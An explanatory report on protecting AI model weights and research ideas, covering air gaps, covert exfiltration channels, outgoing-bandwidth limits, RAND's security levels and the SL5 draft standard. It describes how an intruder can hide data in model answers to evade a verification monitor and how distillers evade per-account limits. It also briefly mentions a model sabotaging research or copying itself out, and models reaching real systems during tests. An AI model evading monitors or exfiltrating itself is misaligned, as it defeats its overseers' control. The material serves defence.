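Migration to post-quantum cryptography is uneven. Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances* reports that post-quantum encryption protected 73 percent of human traffic to Cloudflare's network by December 2026. *The state of the post-quantum Internet* (Westerbaan, 2024) reports that it protected nearly 2 percent of connections in early 2024. A few browser makers and network companies could make most of that change through automatic updates, but older equipment and private networks take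 much longer. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that other federal agencies must move their most important systems to post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, with the rest due by 2035.

For most organisations, the mathematics of their cryptography is unlikely to be the weakest point. One expert quoted by Infosecurity Magazine says attackers very rarely attack even bad cryptography and go for the implementation instead. A computer has to hold the key in memory while using it, and an intruder who can read that memory doesn't need to break the cryptography.

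## Isolation and limits on outgoing data

An intruder who has read a secret in a computer's memory still has to get it out. The unauthorised removal of data is called exfiltration. A defender can make it harder without knowing how the intruder got in, which matters most when the intruder used a zero-day.

### Air gaps

An air-gapped system has no network connection to the outside. An attacker on the internet could not have used the React flaw against an air-gapped server, even an unpatched one. But an isolated system still needs new software, new data and occasional repairs, and the people who provide these can unknowingly bring in malware.

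Stuxnet reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz even though the computers that controlled the plant's centrifuges had no internet connection. The attackers first infected other organisations in Iran, probably because those organisations' staff carried files to the plant. The security company Symantec later traced about 12,000 infections to five such organisations. Stuxnet could spread on USB sticks through a flaw in how Windows displayed icons, so a user only had to open the stick's folder to run it. On computers with the Siemens software used to program the centrifuges' controllers, it changed the controllers' code. The centrifuges then ran at damaging speeds while the operators saw normal readings that Stuxnet had recorded earlier.

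Stuxnet carried its instructions with it, so it could do this damage without sending anything back. A thief has to get data out across the gap. The hard-drive spies that Kaspersky described had a worm for this called Fanny, which saved information from an isolated computer in a hidden storage area on an infected USB stick. It sent the information out when somebody plugged the stick into a connected computer. A drive that fits in a pocket can hold a terabyte, so an air gap protects model weights only if somebody also controls what people carry out.

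### Radio, sound, light and heat

The breaker in the server game got data out by making a processor give off radio signals. Researchers have built many similar channels, most of them in Mordechai Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. All of them need malicious software already running on the isolated computer and a receiver within range. The table gives the highest rate researchers reported for each of six channels between 2013 and 2024, and how long each channel would take to leak a 256-bit encryption key or a terabyte of weights.

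| Channel | Highest rate | Range | 256-bit key | 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, between adjacent computers | 8 bits an hour | 40 centimetres | 32 hours | 114 million years |
| Fan noise | 900 bits an hour | 8 metres | 17 minutes | 1 million years |
| Near-ultrasound, between laptops | 20 bits a second | 20 metres | 13 seconds | 12,700 years |
| Radio from a video cable | 480 bits a second | 7 metres | half a second | 528 years |
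| Radio from memory chips | 1,000 bits a second | 7 metres | a quarter of a second | 254 years |
| Hard-drive light | 4,000 bits a second | line of sight | under a tenth of a second | 63 years |

These are laboratory results, and a real server room is noisier and harder to get a receiver into. A state could probably build better equipment than a university group, but even a channel 100 times faster than the hard-drive light would need more than seven months to leak a terabyte. The channels are a much greater threat to passwords and keys. A spy who has already stolen an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a courier, would need to leak only the key.

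### One-way links and slow ones

Some isolated systems need a regular flow of data in one direction. A data diode is a link that can carry data only one way, typically an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light detector at the other. Software can't reverse the flow, because the receiving end has nothing to send light with. The sender therefore gets no confirmation that a message arrived, and may have to send everything more than once.

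The direction of a data diode depends on what the owner wants to protect. A power station can send readings out through a diode so that engineers elsewhere can see them but nobody can send commands in. An archive of secrets can accept new files through a diode without letting any out. Neither arrangement is enough for a company that runs an AI model for others, because requests have to come in and answers have to go out.

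The company can still limit how fast data goes out. The time a thief needs is:

time = size / rate

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so it takes 8,000 seconds to send at 1 gigabit a second, an ordinary speed for an office network. The table also includes the 70-billion-weight model from the first section and a 10-kilobyte description of a training method, about four pages of text.

| Outgoing rate | 1 terabyte of weights | 140 gigabytes of weights | 10-kilobyte description |
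|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 19 minutes | under a thousandth of a second |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 13 days | under a tenth of a second |
| 1 kilobit a second | 254 years | 35 years | 80 seconds |

A limit on outgoing data can hold even after an unknown exploit has succeeded. Suppose the only cable out of a server room passes through a simple device that can't send more than a megabit a second, and nobody can change its settings from inside the room. An intruder who has taken over every server can choose what to send, but can't send it any faster. The limit therefore holds whatever flaws the servers' software has. It depends on the device and the walls, so its trusted computing base is very small. It doesn't stop an attacker who can bribe somebody to bypass the device or carry out a disk.

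The defender also has to notice the theft before it finishes. In Mandiant's cases, the median espionage intrusion went unnoticed for 122 days, long enough to take the whole terabyte at 1 megabit a second. At 100 kilobits a second, the theft would take about two and a half years, longer than even the BRICKSTORM intruders stayed hidden.

### Making the theft smaller or wider

An intruder can shorten the transfer by shrinking the weights first. Developers often store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 so that a model runs on cheaper hardware, usually with a modest loss of quality. A thief who did the same would have to send only 250 gigabytes instead of a terabyte, which takes 23 days instead of 93 at 1 megabit a second. A defender should therefore calculate the limit from the smallest copy worth stealing.

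Part of a model is less useful to a thief than part of a customer list, because the weights work together and a copy with large pieces missing may produce nonsense. But a thief with plenty of computing power could try to train replacements for the missing pieces, which might cost much less than training the whole model. It would therefore be risky to assume that a stolen copy with 90 percent of the weights is worthless.

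Intruders can also use many channels at once. If 10,000 servers can each send a kilobit a second, together they can send 10 megabits a second, which is enough to send the terabyte in about nine days instead of 254 years. The limit therefore has to apply to the total across all servers and sites. If four sites hold the same weights and each has its own limit of 1 megabit a second, an intruder who has taken over all four needs 23 days to send the weights out.

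### Designs that use the limit

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues puts the most valuable models in weight enclaves, which are isolated parts of a larger network that itself has no outside connection. Training, running and studying a model all require direct access to its weights, so they happen inside an enclave, where only approved and signed programs may run. All other work happens outside the enclave. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave, and the company sets the limit low enough that stealing the weights would take too long to be worthwhile. The standard also requires monitoring, but treats the hardware limit as the measure that still works if monitoring fails.

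Each enclave has to fit in one building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. If a company needs to move more data than the limit allows, it has to send encrypted disks. Relying on disks could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, because the sites normally exchange large amounts of data constantly. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with one exchange of disks a day, but call the idea speculative. The disks also make the encryption keys more valuable to a thief, and any practical limit on outgoing data would still let a key out almost immediately. The draft therefore requires the AI processors to store their keys where the rest of the computer can't read them.

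The design assumes that the model is much larger than the output the company needs from it. Suppose an answer takes up 3 kilobytes. A limit of 1 megabit a second allows about 3.6 million answers a day, probably enough for a company's own researchers. But a public service that sends a billion answers a day sends 3 terabytes, and at that rate an intruder could take a terabyte of weights in eight hours. The draft suggests ways to reduce the output, such as removing the model's working notes from its answers, or having the model write only the plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside the enclave then carries out.

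RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centres designed only to run finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, connects them with data diodes, and uses formal verification for the rules that govern what passes between them. It leaves out every feature the system doesn't need. Such a centre would have limited connectivity, fixed software and few people allowed inside, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use. RAND says companies could build one today with proven technology. That seems plausible for the components, but RAND also recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next steps, so a complete centre is still unproven.

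Anthropic has applied a looser form of the limit to a commercial service. Its *Activating ASL3 protections*, from May 2025, describes controls on outgoing bandwidth as part of a set of measures designed against non-state attackers. Unusually heavy traffic can reveal a theft in progress, which the security system can then block. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult for an intruder to steal the weights before being caught, even after compromising much of its network. The company said it had not yet reached that point, but the work had already helped it learn which data was leaving its systems and why, which it needed to know before setting any limit.

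### Checking that answers carry no hidden data

An intruder who controls a company's servers can hide stolen data in the answers the company sends to customers. Hiding one message inside another that looks innocent is called steganography. For example, where "big" and "large" would fit a sentence equally well, the intruder's program can write "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1. An accomplice with an ordinary account then reads one bit from the answer. A filter that looks for long strings of numbers or strange wording won't detect this.

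*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a check based on how language models choose words. For each token, the model calculates a probability for every candidate, and the software picks one using a random number. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so a second server with the same model, request and seed should pick the same tokens. If the second server picks "big" where the customer received "large", somebody may have interfered.

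The two servers sometimes disagree even when both are honest, because computers round numbers slightly differently, which can change the choice between nearly tied tokens. The check therefore estimates how likely an honest server was to pick each token, and flags choices that rounding can't plausibly explain. An intruder who wants to stay unnoticed can hide data only in the near ties. The second server can also work faster than the first, typically by a factor of three to ten, because it already has the whole answer and doesn't have to produce it token by token.

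On a model with 30 billion weights, the check reduced the data that an intruder could hide to less than 0.5 percent of the outgoing data. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that stealing a terabyte of weights from a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. This is a large improvement for a service that can't accept a tight bandwidth limit. But they tested only open models with 3 to 30 billion weights. The owner also has to trust the second server, which holds another copy of the weights that an intruder could steal.

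The paper's abstract gives a false alarm rate below 1 percent, while its introduction gives 0.01 percent. If the rate applies to whole answers, a service with a million answers a day would get up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and 100 at the second, which a small security team could investigate.

Even 0.5 percent of a terabyte a day is 5 gigabytes. At that rate, the 10-kilobyte description of a training method would get through in less than a fifth of a second, so this check does almost nothing to protect a company's ideas, which need other safeguards.

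### Learning from the answers

A rival can also make use of a model's ordinary answers, with no data hidden in them. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can do the same by opening an account and asking a great many questions. Every answer is genuine, so the check by Rinberg and colleagues doesn't detect the copying.

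The training data can be much smaller than the model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its own strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. If each example contained 16 kilobytes of text, the set would be about 13 gigabytes. Under a limit of 1 megabit a second, a terabyte of weights would take 93 days to steal, but this text would take 28 hours.

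On 8 September 2026, CISA, the NSA and the FBI issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale (date and names from WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026)). According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the agencies say that these companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies reach the models through resellers that hide where requests come from. They also spread the requests over pools of accounts so that no single account exceeds its limit, which defeats per-customer limits in the same way that spreading traffic over many servers defeats per-server limits.

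Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges with the company's models between May and July to Alibaba, 23 million over the same months to Moonshot, and 12 million in two weeks to DeepSeek. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Outsiders can't check these figures, which come from the accuser, but Anthropic is in a good position to count requests to its own service.

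The advisory recommends stricter identity checks and watching for accounts that are active around the clock. It also suggests giving suspected distillers less detailed reasoning, or quietly switching them to a weaker model, though wrongly suspected customers would then get worse answers without knowing why. Anthropic's newer measures have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, according to Hindustan Times, but may cost the company 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. Anthropic says the measures may not keep working. One Chinese developer had already tested over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to find the few that got past Anthropic's earlier defences.

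### How much distillation contributes

The three agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reports. In The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a US official called industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying distillation was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

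Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helps build open models, is also sceptical. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting 16 million exchanges. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert estimated that this came to 150 to 400 billion tokens. He thought that was enough to improve a model meaningfully, since a comparable training set for his team's Olmo 3 had 20 billion, but he didn't consider it a crucial factor. DeepSeek's share was only 150,000 exchanges, which he thought would make a negligible difference.

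His main argument is about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed. The model has to learn from its own attempts, so a rival's answers can't replace them. He later wrote, as natolambert in *How distillation is used today*, that copied answers are most useful for getting a model started in a new field, and that much work remains after that. The strongest model often isn't the best teacher. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that the big gains come from reinforcement learning. His company, Zyphra, also distils, and he suspects that Chinese developers do it mainly because it is cheaper and easier than hiring experts to write examples.

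Anthropic's September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the number Lambert was judging in February, so his estimate of the scale is out of date. His point about reinforcement learning doesn't depend on the scale. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can bring significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but DeepSeek's result with the small model supports the same conclusion. That result is weaker evidence of how much a large model gains when its developers already do extensive reinforcement learning.

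Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted by Hindustan Times, gives an estimate between the two positions. Chinese models are about three to six months behind the best American ones, and he estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. Distillation would then be costing the American companies several months of their lead, which is serious, but it would explain far less than all of China's progress. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that training on a rival's output mainly helps a developer catch up, not overtake. ByteDance's founder seems to agree. He told staff in July that the company wouldn't use distillation, and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result.

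Anthropic's countermeasures may provide a better test than any of these estimates. If they keep working and other American companies adopt similar ones, new Chinese models should fall several months further behind by Khan's estimate, while on Lambert's view the gap should change little. Tighter American limits on chip sales, announced in November 2026, could also widen the gap, which will make the result harder to interpret.

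The surest way to prevent distillation is to keep outsiders from using the model. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which the general public can't use. Lambert doubts that any leading company will soon stop selling access to other companies for use in their software, because that service is too important to the business. The isolated network in the draft by Thiergart and colleagues avoids the problem because only the company that built the models uses them.

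## Security levels for AI model weights

A company that keeps its best model to itself still has to store the weights and load them onto the processors that run the model. Anyone who copies the weights from either place avoids nearly all the cost of making the model. RAND (2024) cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. According to 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, a thief saves at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably much more if talent and infrastructure are included. Running a stolen model is much cheaper. RAND gives a price of less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, so a billion tokens cost under $5,000.

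A thief can copy model weights without removing the original, so the owner may not notice the theft as they would with a stolen prototype engine. The copy works as well as the original, and the owner can't get it back. RAND points to two leaks of advanced models, one from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. A stolen model also lacks most of its maker's safeguards, because the filters that block dangerous requests and the staff who close abusive accounts remain at the company. A thief with some expertise can train the model to stop refusing requests.

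Weights are also hard to protect while in use. A bank can keep a cryptographic key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses the key without releasing it. But a key is a few dozen bytes long, while the weights of a leading model can take up terabytes and are spread over many processors, which can only compute with unencrypted weights. RAND recommends developing a similar device for AI models that would answer requests without releasing the weights.

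The size of a model's weights at least slows a thief down. Most users also don't need to read the weights, so a company can give them an interface that returns only the model's answers.

### How RAND gathered its evidence

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, draws on published sources and interviews with 32 experts. They were 14 senior staff from leading AI companies (eight of whom worked in security), six national security officials, six security experts from industry, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats.

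The researchers listed attack vectors, or ways an attacker could get closer to the weights, and looked for a case in which each had worked against a real system. They kept some vectors without a public case, either because most experts who commented thought the attack was likely to become practical or because several experts said it had already happened in secret. Including secret cases is sensible because the best attacks rarely become public, but readers can't check those cases.

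| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a zero-day |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Breaking the encryption behind a login |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Distilling the model |
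| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up a computer's radio emissions |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Breaking in with weapons |
| Supply-chain attacks | 3 | Corrupting code that the company builds on |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

The top four categories are ordinary cybersecurity, and the experts mostly agreed about them. They disagreed much more about spies, physical break-ins and suppliers, which account for 15 of the 38 vectors. A company can't make up for a weakness in these areas by improving its software, because an attacker may need only one way in.

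### Five attackers and one zero-day

Nevo and colleagues sort attacks into five operational capacities by the resources behind them. The figures for people and money are upper limits for one operation.

| Capacity | Typical attacker | People | Budget | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | 1, with limited expertise | $1,000 | Several days |
| OC2 | Professional looking for easy targets | 1, broadly capable | $10,000 | Several weeks |
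| OC3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | 10 experienced professionals | $1 million | Several months |
| OC4 | Leading cyber institution, standard operation | 100 | $10 million | A year |
| OC5 | Top cyber institution, top-priority operation | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | $1 billion | Years |

OC3 includes insiders because they already have access, even though they usually have far less money and expertise than a syndicate. Protecting against insiders costs about as much as protecting against a syndicate.

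The researchers then scored each vector for each attacker from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a single operation using that vector has up to a 20 percent chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points. The hypothetical target is an average technology company with only basic protection, and an attack succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. The scores are rough summaries of expert opinion, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors.

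For finding and using individual zero-days, amateurs score 1, a lone professional 2, a syndicate 4, and both kinds of state operation 5, which means a chance of more than 80 percent. Prices help explain these scores, since RAND says zero-days sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. A lone professional could buy one of the cheapest with their whole budget, and a syndicate could afford many but not the most expensive. At the highest price, an OC4 operation could buy four and an OC5 operation 400, although states also find their own.

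The two state attackers get the same score here because either can easily use one zero-day. They differ on access to zero-days at scale, for which the five scores are 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5. Nevo and colleagues note that defending against an attacker with two zero-days is very different from defending against one with 50, who can get past monitoring software and a few extra layers of defence. A state may not have to pay for zero-days. Chinese law, for example, requires people who find a flaw to tell the government before they tell the maker.

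The scores for zero-days also predate the AI models that now find them. The start-up that searched FFmpeg found 21 flaws for about $1,000, so at that rate an OC2 attacker could find around 200. Few of these would help an attacker reach model weights, and many wouldn't be exploitable, but a score of 2 now looks low. The score of 2 for distillation, given to both syndicates and standard state operations, also looks low, since by September 2026 American agencies were accusing six companies of doing it on an industrial scale. Nevo and colleagues had noted that the AI-specific scores could change quickly.

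A score also describes only one attempt, but the top states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year across all their targets. If a company faced 20 of these over several years, each with an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 64 percent.

### What each level requires

Each security level is meant to stop attackers at the operational capacity with the same number. RAND gives each level a benchmark, which lists the minimum measures its experts thought a company would need. Each benchmark includes the measures from the levels below it.

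| Level | Should stop | Some of the measures added | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Prompt updates, two-step login, standard security products | None specified |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic professionals | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews, a bug bounty | None specified |
| SL3 | Syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, restricted interfaces to the weights, an insider threat programme | 2 |
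| SL4 | Most standard state operations | Hardware limits on output, encryption of weights in use, the company's own search for zero-days | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority state operations | A completely isolated network, formally verified hardware, very few suppliers | 8 |

The number of layers rises because the attackers have more zero-days. Suppose an attacker has a working exploit for half of all security products. Two independent layers would stop three out of four attempts, and eight would stop 255 out of 256. As with the seven encryption keys, the gain is much smaller if one flaw affects several layers.

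The rule for placing measures is fairly lenient. A measure against a vector goes into the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1, so an attack with up to a 20 percent chance of success doesn't by itself require a measure at that level, although the experts could still add one. A one-in-five chance that a syndicate gets a step closer to its target seems high for weights worth billions, though it may be tolerable for an ordinary company.

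Under this rule, a company that starts to worry about states also has to defend against the vectors that score 1 for the three weaker attackers and higher for a state. There are nine of these by the published scores, although the report's text says eight and its summary says "about a dozen". They include placing a spy among job applicants, getting around physical access controls, and measuring a computer's emissions, and none is a software flaw that the company could patch.

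### The weaker claim for SL5

RAND describes SL1 to SL4 systems as ones that "can likely thwart" the corresponding attackers. Its wording for SL5 is much weaker, describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations". A system meets this description if a reasonable person could make that claim, and even if the claim is true, the system may fail against some of the operations.

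The experts disagreed too much to support anything stronger. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough to stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Evidence is also scarce. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public, and Nevo and colleagues assume that some state methods are unknown to the security profession. In 2024, they considered SL5 not yet achievable. They expected that a company would need help from national security agencies, and that some of the necessary measures would take about five years to develop.

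A claim that model weights are secure against an OC5 attacker is easier to examine if it includes a probability. For example, a company could aim for an 80 percent chance of keeping the weights safe from a top-priority operation for two years. If the odds are the same in every two-year period, the chance of keeping them safe for ten years is only about 33 percent. Nobody has the data to verify such a number, but writing it down would show how much risk the company is accepting.

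The scale also stops at OC5, so it does not cover an attacker with $2 billion or an AI that can do the work of 100,000 experts. It only partly covers the company's own government, because RAND mostly assumes a foreign state acting in secret. RAND warns that companies will have a significantly harder time in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home.

### A draft standard for SL5

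The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants leading AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding they need it. Its draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, came out in March 2026, and the web version was updated in June. The standard contains 43 controls in 10 families and builds on NIST's general catalogue of security controls.

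The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips, and many others would also be necessary. It calls for protecting more than RAND's report does, including research that could help a rival build a similar model, data that an attacker could poison, and the model's output. It also lists the model itself as a possible insider threat, since it might sabotage research or copy itself out, but leaves measures specific to that danger for later versions.

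The main intended user is a company close to automating its own AI research. According to the draft, such a company earns more from using the model internally than from selling access, so it can afford to disconnect the model from the internet. Isolation would ruin a business that depends on answering the public. Few companies will want to adopt the design if selling access remains the main source of income from the most capable models.

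The buildings follow American rules for rooms in which officials handle secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a complete enclosure, with no windows except where safety law requires them. People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind them. They can't bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Racks that hold the weights need their own metal shielding, which must reduce the power of radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion.

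The AI processors, or accelerators, have to protect the weights even if an intruder controls the computer they are installed in. They must be able to block that computer from accessing their memory, encrypt everything they send each other, and run only signed programs. Thiergart and colleagues say existing products fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, rely on the computer's main processor for part of their memory protection.

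An intruder could also misuse signed programs by choosing the order in which they run, and no current accelerator prevents this. Suppose one approved operation copies a block of numbers, another compresses it, and another writes a log. Each is harmless alone, but together they could be used to write the weights into the log. The accelerator could accept operations only in an approved sequence, or the company could merge them into larger operations that it has checked as a whole. The draft leaves open whether either method works for real training and research.

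For suppliers, the draft calls for inventories, inspections, counterfeit checks and security requirements that extend to subcontractors. It also treats outside data as a supply that may have been tampered with, so the data must stay in a separate area until software, and in doubtful cases a person, has checked it for hidden attacks on the model.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. They are unsure whether any detector can find hostile data prepared by a capable attacker, or whether even two encryption devices in series can secure a long-distance link against a state. They also haven't decided on a specific limit for outgoing data, or how valuable it is to have a company's own security chief certify its buildings.

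### Unknown exploits and known good practice

Some of these controls would hold against an exploit nobody has seen before. The air gap and the hardware limit on outgoing data, both described in the previous section, work without recognising an attack, as do shielding and the rule that only approved programs may run near the weights. An accelerator that blocks access from its host computer also protects against every zero-day in the host's operating system, though not against a flaw in the accelerator itself. Requiring two people to approve an action protects against an insider whose motives nobody had guessed, unless both approvers are corrupt.

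RAND applies the same idea from SL3 upwards by reducing the attack surface, the parts of a system that an attacker can reach. It cites the security researcher Mark Dowd, who argues that everything a persistent attacker can reach already counts as a weakness, and that the particular bug they use hardly matters.

Much of SL1 and SL2 is known good practice, such as prompt updates, strong passwords and staff training. So is a good deal of the SL5 draft, where ten of the 43 controls mostly require the company to apply an existing NIST guide on suppliers. These measures mainly stop attacks that somebody has already thought of, but they are worth having because a top state attacker will use an unpatched server or a badly vetted supplier if it finds one.

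Another five controls deal with hostile data and work largely like antivirus software. The company collects samples of detected attacks, updates its detectors and rescans old data. Thiergart and colleagues say that the best current defences of this kind are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Defences for some image classifiers and language models have likewise failed against adaptive attacks. Of these controls, only the isolated area where data waits would still help against a new attack, until somebody lets the data through.

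### Where the developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing security reviews and two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters couldn't independently verify the report, and neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

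In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, told the newspaper they were "not even fully" at SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do a lot more and that the government should require it. In Gupta's account, Anthropic didn't dispute the rating, but replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem needed continued cooperation between companies and governments.

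Anthropic had already admitted much the same, which supports evidence that would otherwise be weak because it comes from anonymous sources and unpublished reviews. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company published a risk report on 14 August covering the period up to 15 July. Gupta writes that Anthropic acknowledged in it that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders or states using advanced methods, and added that it didn't believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level. RAND puts insiders in OC3, so a company that can't stop the more sophisticated ones arguably hasn't fully reached SL3. This fits Rosen's judgement, although Anthropic and RAND may define insiders differently.

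Ordinary mistakes are also still a problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models got into real computer systems during tests. A contractor's test environment was supposed to be closed off but had internet access because it was misconfigured. Nobody stole any weights this way, but misconfiguration is one of RAND's 38 attack vectors, and exploiting it requires no zero-day.

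The companies' published commitments leave out the strongest attackers in different ways. Anthropic designed the protections it activated in May 2025 to stop non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders. That exclusion may also cover people at the cloud companies that host its models, depending on who counts as an insider. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's document, points out that Anthropic's policy doesn't include offensive hacking among its four dangers or set a threshold for it. A model that becomes much better at hacking therefore doesn't automatically trigger stronger protection, even though it would be more valuable to a thief.

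Google DeepMind has tied its security recommendations to RAND's levels. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended roughly SL2 for models that could help with weapons of mass destruction or serious cyberattacks. It recommended SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for those that could replace a team of AI researchers. It did not recommend SL5 for any model, so even its highest recommendation did not cover top-priority state operations. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 listed practices, such as layered defences and strict access control, without linking them to a RAND level, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell which attackers OpenAI has promised to stop.

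Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft SL5 standard, so the companies know what the higher levels involve. Rosen said that isolating systems, tightening supply chains and limiting employees' access could slow the development of the companies' models.

### Do levels turn security into a checklist?

If managers see security as a list of measures, they may spend their budget on the missing items and stop looking for weaknesses that aren't on the list. A single security level can also hide an uneven defence. A company with an isolated network but poorly paid, barely vetted engineers may have most of the SL5 measures and still lose its weights through bribery, an attack vector on which even syndicates score 4.

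RAND notes that general security frameworks have moved away from fixed levels and now let each organisation define its own needs. This suits a company that risks only its own money, but it can lead two companies to very different ideas of what it takes to stop the same attacker. When a theft could harm the public, governments and other outsiders need a common scale for discussing security. RAND says its benchmarks should inform a security team's decisions without replacing them, and that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

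This is a good defence of the levels themselves, because RAND defines them by which attackers fail. A company can carry out every measure in the SL3 benchmark and still not be at SL3 if a syndicate can get in. The benchmark is only the experts' estimate of what SL3 requires. But people don't always distinguish the level from the benchmark. Within two years of RAND's caution, the task force had drafted a standard for SL5, and by December 2026 newspapers were reporting levels as if they were grades.

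The SL3 benchmark calls for testing by an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to the code, and permission to act as an insider. At SL4 the company must also try to steal its own weights. Outside testing is fairly realistic for SL3, since a company can hire people at least as good as most criminals. It is less realistic for the most capable attackers, because a company can't hire 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge. A government could lend some of its experts, but the company couldn't be sure that they would report everything they found, because agencies such as the NSA keep some flaws for their own use.

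## Protecting a research organisation and its ideas

Even if nobody copies a company's model weights, a rival may learn how the company made them. RAND uses the term "algorithmic insight" for a technique or piece of know-how that makes AI training or use more effective. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, such insights halved about every eight months the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance, an efficiency gain of almost threefold each year.

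A stolen model is useful immediately but goes out of date, while a stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. To benefit from the technique, however, the thief needs processors, data and skilled engineers, or a buyer who has them.

### Why ideas are harder to guard than files

A company can keep every copy of its weights on a few servers, but a training method may be in the code, a design document, slides for management, a chat thread and the memories of everyone who worked on it. An attacker needs only one of these, so the company has to protect them all.

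A trick that fits in a sentence, which anyone can remember, is easier to steal than a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody can memorise. Outsiders can also work out some techniques from how a product behaves. The most valuable ideas are not always the hardest to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most current language models, which is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A bandwidth limit that delays the theft of model weights for months still lets a page of text out in under a second, and someone who has memorised the page doesn't need the network.

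Companies also share ideas widely among staff so that they can build on each other's work. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own job, according to five people cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them. The security firm Hacktron AI says three of its researchers used an Anthropic model in July 2026 to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and reached the repository. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under stricter controls.

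### Yudkowsky's four levels

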